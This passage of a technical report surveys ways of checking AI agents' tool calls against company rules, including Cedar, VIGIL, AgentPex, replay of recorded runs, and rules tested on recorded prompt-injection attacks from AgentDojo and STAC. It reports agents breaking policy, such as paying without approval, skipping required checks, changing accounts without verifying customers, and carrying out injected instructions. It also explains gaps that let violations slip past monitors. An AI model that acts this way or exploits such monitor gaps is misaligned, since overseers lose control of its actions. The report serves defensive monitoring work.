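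In AWS's system, context.input contains the arguments of the tool call. The list context.approvals was added for this example, and another program has to supply it. Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, and AWS emphasises that identical requests always get the same decision. In run 3, the agent's requests at steps 3 and 4 are identical, both for 400 to Acme, so a policy that uses only the arguments must allow both or refuse both, which is wrong for one of them. The monitor can treat the two requests differently only if the context has changed between them.

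A program outside Cedar therefore has to record the approvals and put them into the context of each request. If the program only adds approvals to the list, the policy gives the right result for runs 1 and 2 but wrongly allows the second payment in run 3. If the program also removes each approval once the agent has used it, the same policy refuses that payment. The context also has to include any times the policy needs. One of AWS's examples refuses refunds more than 90 days after an order by comparing the order date with the current time, both taken from the context.

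Cedar has no memory, but its policies can be checked in a way that is hard to do for Python code. An analysis program can translate policies into mathematical formulas and compare two versions over all possible requests. AWS gives the example of a discount policy that excludes limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The analysis shows that the new version is more permissive, even though an extra condition looks stricter. For example, an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, which the old policy refused.

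This is a strong argument for using Cedar for rules about single calls, such as a cap on payments. For the payment rule, the analysis can verify the simpler part, that the policy requires a matching entry in context.approvals, but it can't detect an error in the program that fills the list.

### Temporal policies and a constraint solver

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) makes the history part of the rule again. Its monitor checks whether agents obey the instructions that come with "skills", packages of guidance and scripts that companies publish for agents to use. The monitor first turns each tool call into an event with four parts: an action, named arguments, a status (success or error) and a shortened copy of the output.

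A policy consists of statements, and most statements take one of six forms. Absence, precedence and response work like the patterns of the same names in temporal logic. The other three require a response within a given number of events, require that a matter be settled by the end of the run, or forbid something after a given event until another event has occurred. A variable x can require two events to have the same value. With words in place of some of the one-letter symbols, the payment rule is a precedence statement:

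```
prec( action ∈ {send_money} ∧ payment = x,
      action ∈ {request_approval} ∧ output ~ "approved" ∧ payment = x )
```

The event written second must happen first, and x must be the same in both events. The sign ~ means the output matches a text pattern.

The event mapping would have to create the argument "payment", which combines payee and amount into one value, such as "Acme, 400". All of Li and colleagues' examples match only one value across events, but the payment rule must match two, the payee and the amount. Separate statements for the payee and the amount would allow payments that nobody approved. If a person approved 400 for Acme and 900 for Bolt, a payment of 900 to Acme would satisfy both statements.

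To evaluate a statement, VIGIL uses a constraint solver, a program that decides whether a set of conditions can all be true together. For run 2, the monitor proceeds as follows:

1. It writes down the facts of the run. Event 1 is an inbox reading, event 2 is an approval for "Acme, 400", event 3 is a payment for "Bolt, 400", and they happened in that order.
2. It writes one condition for each event: if this event is a payment, then some earlier event is an approval with the same value of "payment".
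3. It asks the solver whether the facts and all three conditions can be true together.

Events 1 and 2 aren't payments, so their conditions hold automatically. The condition for event 3 requires event 1 or event 2 to be an approval for "Bolt, 400". The facts rule out both, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means the run breaks the rule.

The solver also returns an unsatisfiable core, a minimal set of conditions that contradicts the facts. Here it contains only the condition for event 3. Each condition belongs to one event, so the monitor can report the payment to Bolt as the offending call and, in a live check, block it. If a finished run contained two unapproved payments, a minimal core would include the condition for only one of them, since one is enough for a contradiction.

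The solver isn't necessary for a rule this simple, because all the values in the record are already known and a short loop over the events would give the same result. But with the solver, one procedure works for every policy and identifies the call that broke the rule, so nobody has to write a new monitor for each skill.

The method treats the record as complete, so it assumes that anything not in it didn't happen. This lets the monitor conclude that an approval is missing. If someone approved Bolt's invoice by telephone and the approval wasn't recorded, VIGIL would still block the payment.

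Run 3 satisfies the precedence statement, as it did the data rule. The company could add an "until" statement that requires a fresh approval before each further payment. This catches run 3, although the core then identifies the legitimate payment at step 3, because that payment started the forbidden interval. The statement would also block an agent that obtained approvals for both Acme and Bolt before paying either. The published language cannot express limits in hours, because it counts events and has no clock.

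Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs they had labelled by hand, 72 with a violation and 80 without. They compared it with AgentSpec, Progent (which grants permissions for individual tool calls) and Claude Opus 4.6, which judged each run as a whole.

| System | Violating runs caught (of 72) | Benign runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
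| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's detection rate is therefore 96% and its benign firing rate 10% (stated as "below 10%" in the abstract). This is a good result, but the comparison favours VIGIL in two ways. Li and colleagues kept a run as violating only if they could identify both the broken obligation and the responsible events in the record, which suits a monitor that works from the record. They also gave AgentSpec no memory of earlier calls, although its predicates can receive the whole trajectory. AgentSpec caught 34 violations using only rules about single calls, and a programmer could have raised that number with more work.

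VIGIL's advantage almost disappears when most violations are visible in a single call. Li and colleagues also ran the systems on SafeAgentBench and on AgentDojo, which tests agents against attacks in the text they read. They compared F1 scores, which combine the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that were correct. VIGIL narrowly came first on both, with 94.2% to the judge's 94.1% on AgentDojo and 96.3% to AgentSpec's 96.0% on SafeAgentBench. A company whose rules all concern single calls has little reason to adopt a temporal language.

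A further test used 216 runs with skills published by companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, of which Li and colleagues confirmed 34. In one case, a Databricks skill required agents to stop if a command-line program was missing or older than a certain version. The agent carried on even though its version check hadn't confirmed a suitable version. Li and colleagues had replaced the external programs with stand-ins that only recorded the calls, so nothing was deployed. The 34 confirmed cases don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many violations the other runs contained.

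Some of VIGIL's errors arise when a language model drafts its statements from the skill's documentation. The later steps are deterministic. In one benign run, the documentation restricted bulk calendar changes, but the draft left out the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged the agent for moving a single appointment. Drafting also takes about 4 of the 4.4 seconds that VIGIL needs per run on average, while the solver takes 0.27 seconds.

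### What the author still has to code by hand

The four languages divide the work between the rule and the code around it very differently.

| | AgentSpec | Invariant Labs | Cedar | VIGIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | only inside predicates | order and fixed counts, but no "never earlier" | only if another program puts it in the context | yes, through six temporal forms |
| Data across events | only inside predicates | yes, by comparing fields | only through the context | equal values in two events |
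| Time | only inside predicates | no clock in the documented operators | yes, if the context contains the times | number of events, no clock |
| Readability | very easy, but the rule's text can hide its main condition | easy for Python programmers | easy, even for many non-programmers | short, but the reader must know the six forms |
| Hand-coded parts | every predicate specific to the field | checks beyond the built-in detectors, including searches for a missing event | the program that records history and fills the context | the event mapping for unfamiliar tools, and the text patterns |

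Much of the difficulty of a rule lies in the last row. For example, AgentSpec's predicate `is_destructive_cmd` is supposed to be true if a command is destructive. The rule that uses it is five lines long and requires asking the user before the agent runs a command for which the predicate is true. The rule is easy to read and agree with, but someone still has to write the function behind the predicate. Wang and colleagues suggest testing whether the code contains a command such as "rm", which deletes files on Unix systems.

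A plain search for the letters "rm" would also match "confirm" and "terraform". Searching for the whole word avoids this but misses "find . -delete", which deletes files without using "rm", and "> report.txt", which empties a file. A longer list of commands will catch these, but it will miss deletions inside a script the agent writes, because the command is then just "python cleanup.py". VIGIL missed a violation of this kind. An agent ran a script called secure_archive.py, which made an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file without first running the integrity check that the policy required. All of this happened inside the script, so the trajectory showed a single call.

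Better tools for reading code help. Invariant Labs' *Reference for Rule Writing* includes a rule that passes a proposed command to Semgrep, a program that searches code for dangerous patterns. This is much more reliable than looking for two letters. But whether a command is destructive also depends on the file. Commands that look the same may delete a harmless temporary copy or the only copy of the accounts. To distinguish them, the predicate needs information about what is on the disk or whether the agent created the file earlier in the run. A rule that seemed to concern a single call is then history-dependent, and that dependence is hidden in a function that few people will ever read.

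Predicates can go wrong even when the question is simple. The package page from Invariant Labs displays a rule against sending emails outside the company after reading the inbox. The rule recognises outside addresses with a regular expression, a notation for text patterns, and the expression has the company's domain in square brackets:

```
.*@[^ourcompany.com$].*
```

In this notation, square brackets stand for a single character, so the rule tests only the first character after the @. It fires on gmail.com because "ourcompany.com" doesn't contain a "g", but it doesn't fire on yahoo.com or outlook.com because "ourcompany.com" does contain a "y" and an "o". The temporal part of the rule, "read the inbox, then send an email", is correct.

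Li and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a monitor misses more violations when it misreads individual calls than when its rules are drafted less carefully. VIGIL caught 69 of the 72 violating runs. It caught 46 without the step that identifies the arguments of a call, such as file paths and script names, and 65 without the structured format that helps the language model translate a policy. The experiments didn't directly compare predicates with temporal operators.

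The payment rule avoids most of this trouble because send_money has separate arguments for the payee and the amount. The rule's author only has to compare them with the approval and make sure that "Acme" and "Acme Ltd" count as the same company. If the agent paid by typing commands into a terminal, the same rule would need a predicate as hard to write as is_destructive_cmd. A company can therefore make its rules much easier to write by giving the agent narrow tools. If the agent has a delete_file tool that takes one path, and no general command line, the author doesn't have to guess which commands delete files.

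## Where rules come from and how a rule is tested

The payment rule is one sentence long, and the company knew what it wanted before it chose a language. Many organisations start from far more text. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) had a language model list the rules in the instructions of a simulated airline's customer-service agent. It listed 68 rules about the agent's messages and 36 about the order of its actions.

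Few developers want to write a hundred rules by hand, so they start from existing material, which may be a policy document, a language model's general knowledge, a record of past runs or a fixed bug. Each source tends to produce its own kind of mistake.

### Policy documents and prompts

AgentPex, a program by Sharma and colleagues, takes an agent's system prompt, the descriptions of its tools and a recorded run. A language model reads the prompt once for each type of rule: what the agent may write, which actions must come in which order, which tool calls must never directly follow which others, and what values an argument may have. The model is instructed to list only rules that the text states explicitly. It also predicts the sequence of tool calls that the task should need. Further model calls then score the run against each list from 0 to 100.

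AgentPex's monitor is itself a language model, so a company that wants the same verdict every time would have to translate the extracted sentences into a language such as AgentLTL.

Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 runs of customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The runs came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are all old models by now. Of 58 Claude runs with a perfect score on the benchmark, 48 (83%) broke at least one extracted rule. In 449 of 723 recorded violations, Claude had written to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the prompt forbade but which usually did no harm. A rarer but much more serious violation occurred seven times, when o4-mini changed an account without first verifying who the customer was. Someone therefore has to decide which extracted rules are worth an alarm.

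Sharma and colleagues checked the accuracy of the extracted rules by tracing ten of them back to the prompt. Nine matched it fully, and the tenth had lost a condition. They also examined 13 violations that AgentPex had flagged and found all of them genuine. These samples are very small. If one flag in five were wrong, a sample of 13 would still contain no wrong flags about 5% of the time.

Dropping a condition is probably the mistake to watch for when extracting rules. Suppose the company's handbook says "Payments above 50 need a person's approval". If the extraction drops "above 50", the monitor blocks every small payment, and someone will complain within a day. Nobody will complain if the extraction drops the condition from "Regular suppliers need no approval if the amount matches the contract", even though the agent can then pay a regular supplier any amount without approval.

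*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, an IBM Research framework that compiles policy documents into guard code for an agent's tools before deployment. At run time, the guards check the agent's actions against the policy. Langflow, a program for assembling agents from ready-made components, offers ToolGuard as a beta feature. According to Langflow's *Policies (Beta)*, a language model writes a specification of each guard, then turns it into executable code. Langflow lets a person read, change and approve that code before switching it on. The guards run from saved files, so a company that revises its policy has to generate them again.

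Winston, Winston and Just (2026) use a constraint solver in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*. According to Elkoussy and Perez, the method compiles policies into SMT-LIB, the standard input language for such solvers, and checks tool calls before they execute. A solver can also look for conflicts between rules written in this form. If one rule forbids unapproved payments and another requires the agent to pay every tax bill by its due date, the solver can produce a case in which the agent must break one of them, such as an unapproved tax bill that is due today.

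In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a separate checking function for each rule in a policy, and a map from tool calls to the functions they trigger. For instance, a call to cancel_order triggers a check on where the refund goes. The model can also write a formal specification of the rule first, and then write the function in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, with a proof that the function meets the specification.

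The proof rules out mismatches between the specification and the code, but it doesn't check whether the specification matches the policy, which is where conditions get lost. If the model leaves "above 50" out of the specification, the function will enforce the wrong rule and the proof will still be correct. A model can also add restrictions that the policy doesn't support. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which generates whole workflows from policies, warns of such additions and of workflows that reproduce errors in the policy itself. It therefore recommends that the policy's owners review the result.

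Even a perfectly extracted rule has the same gaps as its source. The company's sentence doesn't specify whether one approval covers two payments, so a tool that extracts only explicit rules will let run 3 pass. The policy's owner has to notice the gap and decide whether one approval is enough.

### Rules that a language model writes

If no policy document exists, a developer can ask a language model to write the rules. In their AgentSpec paper of March 2025, Wang and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from late 2024. For the household robot, o1's rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%.

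Recall, which this report calls the detection rate, is the share of hazardous cases that the rules caught. They caught about 71 of every 100 and missed the other 29. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and four or five of every 100 alarms were false. Someone relying on these rules could take each alarm seriously but conclude very little from the absence of one.

The precision figure also depends on how many of the test cases were hazardous. If half were, for example, the rules fired on about 3.3% of the harmless cases, which is their benign firing rate. Hazards are usually much rarer in production. If 10 of 10,000 runs are hazardous, rules with the same detection rate and benign firing rate will raise about 7 correct alarms and 330 false ones, and precision falls to about 2%. A company should therefore ask for the benign firing rate, which doesn't change with the number of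 hazards.

In the other two settings, o1's rules identified 87.26% of the risky code and kept the driving software within the law in 5 of 8 scenarios. The paper's figures show that hand-written rules did better in all three settings. A current model would probably write better rules than o1 did, although these figures can't show how much better. The likely fault would still be a missing rule, which is harder for a reviewer to catch than a bad one because the reviewer has to think of it without help.

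### Rules inferred from what usually happens

Programmers have extracted rules from recorded behaviour for more than two decades, and their best-known tool is Daikon. It works on ordinary programs:

1. It runs the program, usually on its existing tests, and records the values of variables whenever the program enters or leaves a function.
2. It inserts those variables into a fixed library of templates, such as "x is never negative" or "x is at most y".
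3. It discards every candidate that a recorded value contradicts and reports the others as likely invariants.

A similar tool applied to a thousand runs of the invoice agent might find that every payment follows an approval of the same payee and amount, that no payment exceeds 1,900, and that the agent never pays anyone on a Sunday. All three statements are true of those runs, but the company wants only the first as a rule. The agent would break the second by correctly paying an invoice for 2,000.

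The tool can also discard a good rule. If run 2 is among the thousand runs, the payment to Bolt contradicts the payment rule, so the tool discards that rule. A developer could keep rules that hold in, say, 99% of runs, but a mistake that the agent makes in every run will look like a requirement.

*Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) replaces Daikon's templates with a language model. Its tool, Oca, gives the model a function and some of the code around it, and prompts it for up to five conditions that should hold when the program enters or leaves the function. Oca then inserts the conditions into the program, runs the tests and drops any condition that turns out false. The model can generate conditions that no template covers, such as "if the input already has the right type, the function returns it unchanged".

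To compare the tools, Arvan and colleagues sampled 50 surviving invariants from each, covering 19 functions in six open-source Java projects. One author rewrote Daikon's output in Java so that the other two couldn't tell which tool had produced each invariant. The two reviewers judged whether each invariant followed from the code and its purpose or just happened to hold in the tests. They agreed on 89 of the 100, and a third author settled the rest.

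| | Daikon | Oca |
|---|---|---|
| False invariants in the sample | 38 of 50 (76%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| Real bugs exposed, in a separate trial | 4 of 25 | 9 of 25 |

The language model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, so a stronger one might do better still. The improvement probably comes from the model's access to names and comments, which give some indication of what the programmer intended, whereas Daikon uses only values.

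These figures come from ordinary Java programs and may not carry over to agents. A reviewer can read a Java function's code to decide whether an invariant is true, but can judge an agent's habit only against what the company wants. The comparison does suggest that a language model could propose rules from the prompt and the tool descriptions, and that the company could then use recorded runs to eliminate the rules that harmless work contradicts. The company would still have to review the eliminated rules, in case a run that contradicted one of them was like run 2.

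Other researchers infer facts about tools, which change less than an agent's habits. In *Contract2Tool*, Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026) have a language model write a "contract" for each tool, stating what must be true before an agent calls it, what the call changes and how risky it is. The model works from the tool's name, description, documentation and recorded calls that show the state before and after. Another program uses the contracts to show the agent only the tool it needs next.

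The test used 100 synthetic tools. With contracts from documentation alone, the program showed the right next tool in 84.1% of 283 steps, and with recorded calls it did so in every step. Recorded calls helped with one search tool, for example, because models inferred from its description that it returns a list of calendar events, but the next tool needs an event's identifier, and only the recorded state shows that the search supplies one. Agents succeeded on 98% of complete tasks with learned contracts, 99% with hand-written ones, and 77.5% when they could see all 100 tools. The test was fairly easy, because the tools were simulated, most recorded calls were successful, and the model's output had to fit a list of state variables prepared in advance.

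Such contracts can help the company decide which tools the payment rule must cover. If the learned contract of a tool called settle_invoice shows that it transfers money, the rule must cover settle_invoice as well as send_money. But recorded calls only show what a tool needs in order to work, not what the company requires before an agent may use it. The payment to Bolt in run 2, for example, worked without an approval. Suresh Babu and Iyer themselves want people to review contracts for tools that send, delete or share things.

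### Rules written after a failure

The narrowest source of rules is a bug that somebody already understands. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that stores agents' runs, step by step, in a database. The system includes "evaluators", which are regression checks that a team writes once it knows what went wrong. A check fails if the same pattern appears again, for example if an agent skips a required tool or leaks a secret into a report for users. A coding agent can also search recent code changes for bug fixes and write the checks itself.

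An evaluator can be a text pattern, a yes/no question to a small decision model, or a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Suppose the company has found run 2 and has already sorted its events into a table of payments and a table of approvals. It could then write:

```
SELECT p.run, p.step FROM payments p
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM approvals a
  WHERE a.run = p.run AND a.step < p.step
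    AND a.payee = p.payee AND a.amount = p.amount)
```

The query lists every payment without a matching earlier approval. It uses "NOT EXISTS" to express directly that something hasn't happened, which the documented patterns of Invariant Labs' language couldn't do.

A hurried developer would more likely write a check for payments to Bolt. That check would catch a repeat of run 2 but miss the same fault with any other payee, and it would also flag Bolt invoices that the company has approved. Checks written after a failure tend to describe the incident too closely, so someone has to work out which feature of the run was wrong.

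Dar gives no figures on how many faults such checks catch, and he calls the yes/no questions experimental because nobody has yet tested them across the whole system. Still, a rule from this source has an advantage over the others because it comes with a real run that it must flag.

### Test runs for a rule

A rule is a small program, and a developer can test it like one. The simplest test is a list of short runs, each with the verdict it should get. The monitor reads only events, so the developer can type them by hand without starting an agent.

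Testing a rule on a few obvious runs can miss its faults. The previous section's faulty rule in Invariant Labs' language, which reported any payment to a payee other than an approved one, gave the right verdict on runs 1 and 2. Its faults appear only after small changes to run 2. It therefore helps to change one detail of each run at a time, including some changes that should alter the verdict and some that shouldn't. In the following table, the company has decided that each approval covers one payment.

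| Run | Change | Correct verdict | Mistake that the run reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | passes | |
| 1 | the agent pays 4,000 | violation | the rule compares only payees |
| 1 | the person refuses | violation | the rule reads the request and ignores the answer |
| 1 | payment comes before approval | violation | the rule ignores order |
| 1 | the agent reads the inbox again before paying | passes | the rule wants the approval immediately before the payment |
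| 2 | none | violation | the rule accepts any approval |
| 2 | a person also approves Bolt for 400 before the payment | passes | approval of one payee forbids payments to others |
| 2 | nobody approves anything | violation | the rule works only if an approval exists |
| 3 | none | violation | one approval covers any number of payments |
| 3 | a person approves Acme twice before the first payment | passes | the rule wants a new approval after each payment |

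The company can also change the rule instead of the runs. If it deletes the comparison of amounts and every run still gets the right verdict, the test list has no case that depends on that comparison. The three original runs have this weakness because every amount in them is 400.

For a complicated policy, the correct verdict may not be obvious from the event list. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore execute the tool calls in a working environment and record the outcomes to help decide whether each call complied. The outcome shows, for example, whether the bank rejected an attempted payment. They built cases for ten families of policies, with 698 scenarios for training a guard model and another 254 for human-reviewed tests. Keeping test cases separate matters for hand-written rules too, because a developer who keeps adjusting a rule until it passes a list of runs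 has shown only that it fits that list.

### Rules that pass because nothing happened

A rule can pass a test only because the situation it covers never arose. The payment rule is "if the agent makes a payment, there is an earlier approval", so a run without payments satisfies it, whatever the second half requires. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. A simple way to detect it is to replace the second half with "false", so that *G (pay → O approved)* becomes *G (pay → false)*, which means "the agent never pays". If a run satisfies this version too, it satisfied the original vacuously.

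Elkoussy and Perez met the problem with a rule against invented answers. Write ent(a) for the file paths, identifiers and numbers in the agent's answer a, and out(τ) for the items that appear in the tool outputs of run τ. The rule is

*∀e ∈ ent(a): e ∈ out(τ)*

The rule requires every item in the answer to appear in some tool output. An answer such as "I could not find this function" contains no items, so it satisfies the rule without any evidence.

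In one experiment, three models that could list directories and read files were asked where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 public Python projects. The default prompt let them answer freely, while a strict prompt told them to answer only from what they had retrieved or to refuse. The experiment produced 1,917 usable runs.

| Model | Prompt | Satisfied the rule | Satisfied the rule and answered correctly |
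|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | default | 51.8% | 3.4% |
| | strict | 54.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | default | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | strict | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | default | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| | strict | 13.1% | 3.4% |

Elkoussy and Perez report that most of the gain in the two larger models comes from refusals. A refusal is often better than a guess, but it isn't a supported answer, and both count the same under the rule. A developer who looked only at the third column would wrongly conclude that the strict prompt had made Gemma eight times as reliable.

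The rule may also reject answers that the run supports. Elkoussy and Perez compared it with a language model that judged whether the run supported each claim in the answer. The rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%, and they conclude that satisfying the rule is necessary but not sufficient for the judge to accept an answer. Their figures don't fit that conclusion. The two agreed on 77.6% of the runs, so both accepted only about 2.5% of the answers, and the rule must have rejected more than half of those the judge accepted. Either the judge was too lenient or the rule rejected supported answers, perhaps because a path in the answer didn't exactly match its form in the tool output. Someone would have to read those answers to find out which.

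Adding "the answer contains at least one item" to the rule would stop refusals from passing, but it would also report every honest refusal as a violation. It is better to keep separate counts of answers with support, answers without support, and answers with nothing to check. The invoice agent's runs should be counted the same way. A single run without payments is harmless, since the inbox may have contained no invoices. But if the payment rule passes a thousand runs and none contains a payment, something is probably broken. For example, a developer may have renamed send_money to transfer_funds, so the monitor no longer recognises payments.

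### Tests that start from the requirement

A developer who writes test runs by looking at the rule will tend to miss the cases the rule leaves out. Microsoft's open-source tool ASSERT starts from the written requirement instead. It divides the requirement into categories of behaviour and generates conversations that vary the kind of record, the request and the pressure from the user. It then runs them on the real agent and records the agent's tool calls.

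Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* applies ASSERT to a demonstration agent for bank support. The agent was required to have verified authorization before reading or changing customer records with a sensitive risk rating. It already had a correct, tested check, but only for deposit accounts. The services for loans, brokerage records and client records were added later and did not call the check. Tests of the check could not have revealed this, because it gave the right answer whenever it ran.

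Microsoft then compared remedies on a fixed set of 72 test prompts. The original agent broke the requirement in 8% of cases, and a stronger warning in the prompt reduced this to 6%. A rule that checked the risk rating of every record, whatever its type, reduced it to 0%. The rule used the format of the Agent Control Specification, Microsoft's companion project. These results come from a vendor's own demonstration, and Microsoft says that they illustrate a method and don't estimate how common such gaps are. A similar gap would appear if the invoice company added a tool that pays by card, because a rule that names only send_money would miss those payments and still pass all of its tests.

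ASSERT also generates legitimate requests, which the agent should fulfil. A second trial, about customers who claim an authority they don't have, compared a hardened prompt with a classifier on 120 new cases. Both eliminated the forbidden behaviour, but the agent mishandled 47% of the legitimate cases with the hardened prompt, compared with 27% with the classifier and 27% with neither.

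## Checking recorded runs

The test runs in the previous section were short lists of events that a developer could type by hand. A company whose invoice agent has been running for a few months also has real trajectories, perhaps thousands of them. The company can check a rule against every trajectory without running the agent again, which researchers call replay.

### The replay procedure

Replay takes a set of stored runs and one or more rules, and works as follows:

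1. Load the trajectory of one run.
2. Go through its entries in order and apply the event mapping. This turns each tool call or result into an event of a shared type, such as "payment to Acme of 400", or drops it if no rule needs it.
3. Clear the monitor's memory, then feed it the events one at a time.
4. After each event, note the verdict. If the event breaks a rule, save the run, the step and the rule.
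5. At the end of the run, note the verdict on rules that only a complete run can settle, such as "every approval is eventually followed by a payment".
6. Start again with the next run.

Suppose the company decides that each approval covers one payment. The monitor then keeps a count of unused approvals for each payee and amount. All three example runs begin with the same two steps, so the table lists those once.

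| Run and step | Entry in the trajectory | Event | Unused approvals of Acme for 400 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all runs, step 1 | read_inbox returns the emails | inbox reading | 0 | no violation |
| all runs, step 2 | request_approval returns "Acme, 400, approved" | approval for Acme, 400 | 1 | no violation |
| runs 1 and 3, step 3 | call to send_money with "Acme, 400" | payment to Acme, 400 | 0 | no violation |
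| run 2, step 3 | call to send_money with "Bolt, 400" | payment to Bolt, 400 | 1 | violation |
| run 3, step 4 | call to send_money with "Acme, 400" | payment to Acme, 400 | 0 | violation |

Replay therefore reports run 2 at step 3 and run 3 at step 4. Under the original rule, which lets one approval cover any number of payments, it would report only run 2. If the monitor also kept its memory between runs, it might miss run 2 as well, because an approval of Bolt for 400 from last month would cover the payment.

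A recording also contains the result of each payment, which a live check can't have. If the bank was offline and send_money returned an error, the agent will probably try again. The trajectory then shows one approval followed by two payment calls, like run 3, although only one payment went through. The mapping should therefore let a payment use up an approval only if the payment succeeded. An unapproved attempt should still count as a violation when it fails, since only the bank's outage stopped the payment.

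Some systems condense the verdicts into a score. Elkoussy and Perez give each constraint a weight and compute

*score = 1 − (total weight of the violated constraints) / (total weight of all constraints).*

This is useful for comparing two versions of an agent, but it's a poor way to find dangerous runs. If the company had ten rules of equal weight, run 2 could pay the wrong supplier and still score 0.9.

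### Before a release and after an incident

Developers can replay recorded runs as part of the ordinary test suite before a release. *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) does this for agents written in Java. Each test case contains a recorded run, the rules for it and the expected verdict. The checks should reject some of these runs. In one, a user asks for the details of a product, and the rules allow only a direct lookup. The agent answers correctly but breaks the rules by searching the catalogue first, so the test passes only if the checks reject the run.

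The framework classified all 55 cases correctly, 30 with a planted fault and 25 without, taking an average of about 3.4 microseconds per case. Gupta wrote both the cases and the rules, so this is evidence that the checks work as intended, but it doesn't estimate their accuracy on real runs.

Old recordings can be used to test the rule and the monitor, but not a new version of the agent. If a developer rewrites the prompt and replays last month's runs, every verdict will be the same as before, however badly the new version behaves. The company has to record the new version working through test invoices with a simulated bank, then replay those recordings. Gupta proposes such a step but didn't build it. He also warns against automatically updating the expected behaviour to match the latest runs, because a new fault would then become the standard for later versions.

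After the release, the same procedure works on production logs, even for rules written after the runs were recorded. Suppose the company discovers the double payment in run 3 in September and only then decides to allow one payment per approval. It can replay the whole year's runs to find other double payments. It needs the full trajectories to do this, because an event mapping drops whatever the existing rules don't use. If the company had stored only "payment to Acme of 400", it couldn't check a later rule about bank account numbers.

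Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, study another way to prepare old runs for rules that haven't been written yet. A language model reads each run once and writes a short factual account of it, and a model later checks each new rule against the account alone. For eight rules on long runs, this used about a fifth of the tokens that rereading would have. They compared the accounts with a record made by fixed extraction rules, which picked out addresses, amounts, file paths and similar details. The accounts did clearly better on four rules that combined several facts. With the accounts, a violating run got a higher suspicion score than a compliant one about 78% of the time, compared with 62% for the extracted record and 50% for guessing. The extracted record did better on several rules about single actions. The accounts sometimes left out evidence from long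 tool outputs and from the contents of messages.

A fixed mapping is better for the payment rule because the payee and the amount are already separate arguments. The written accounts are more attractive for rules about what an email said. In either case, a company should keep the original trajectories.

### Five generic rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues carried out a large replay study in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They used MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic with variables and time limits, on collections of runs published by other researchers.

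One collection of recorded runs came from the AgentDojo benchmark. In an attacked run, the text that the agent reads while working on a user's task contains an attacker's instruction, and the benchmark records whether the agent carried it out. The main analysis covered 6,680 attacked runs and 123 benign ones from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the attack succeeded in 1,931 of the attacked runs. The other main collection, STAC, consists of 483 attacks, each spread over several tool calls that look harmless until the last one.

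All five rules had the same form, "no action of this kind without an approval earlier in the run". The kinds were deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing a device or setting. For deletion, the formula is

*G ∀a (destructive(a) → O approved(a)).*

The event mapping relied on tool names. It treated a name containing "transfer" or "buy" as a financial action and a name containing "confirm" or "approve" as an approval. In one STAC run, the agent called search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. The mapping dropped the first two calls and left an approval followed by a deletion, so no rule fired. The mapping also ignored the calls' arguments, so the rules checked only the order of events and would have passed run 2.

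The rules fired on 1,354 of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks (70.1%) and on the final step of 347 of the 483 STAC attacks (71.8%). They also fired on 36 of the 123 benign runs (29.3%), though with so few benign runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 22% and 38%. STAC has no benign runs to compare its detection rate against. The rules caught far less on R-Judge, another collection, where much of the harm lies in what a text says.

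Two other monitors, one of them developed independently, flagged the same 347 STAC attacks as MonPoly, so the figure is unlikely to come from a bug in MonPoly. The agreement is not evidence that the rules or the event mapping are correct, because all three monitors used the same ones.

The averages hide large differences between AgentDojo's four groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
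|---|---|---|
| banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| workspace (email, calendar) | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

The rules had their highest detection rate on banking tasks, but they would also be the most annoying to use there, because moving money is both the attacker's aim and the agent's job. Banking accounted for only 24 of the 123 benign runs but 19 of the 36 false alarms. On the other tasks together, the rules fired on 17% of benign runs.

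Results also varied with the model. Across the 22 sets of undefended runs in AgentDojo's release, detection ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and benign firing from 16.7% to 34.8%. A company therefore can't use the GPT-4o figures to predict how the rules would perform on its own agent, especially because current models behave quite differently.

The timing of the alarm also matters if a monitor is meant to prevent harm. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% a rule fired at that call. Some of the early alarms were probably luck, because the rules react to any action of a risky type and may have fired on something the user had asked for.

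### Approvals that nobody could give

The rules were meant to allow a risky action after an approval, but none of the AgentDojo runs contained one. AgentDojo sends the agent a single message with the task, and the agent then works alone until it finishes. None of its 68 tools asks for approval, and the user has no chance to answer a question. "approved(a)" was therefore false throughout every run, and the deletion rule amounted to

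*G ∀a ¬destructive(a),*

or "the agent never deletes anything". Kekatos and colleagues say themselves that a list of forbidden keywords would have reached the same verdicts. The earlier section on testing described rules that pass because the situation they cover never arises. This is the opposite fault, in which every action that a rule covers breaks it.

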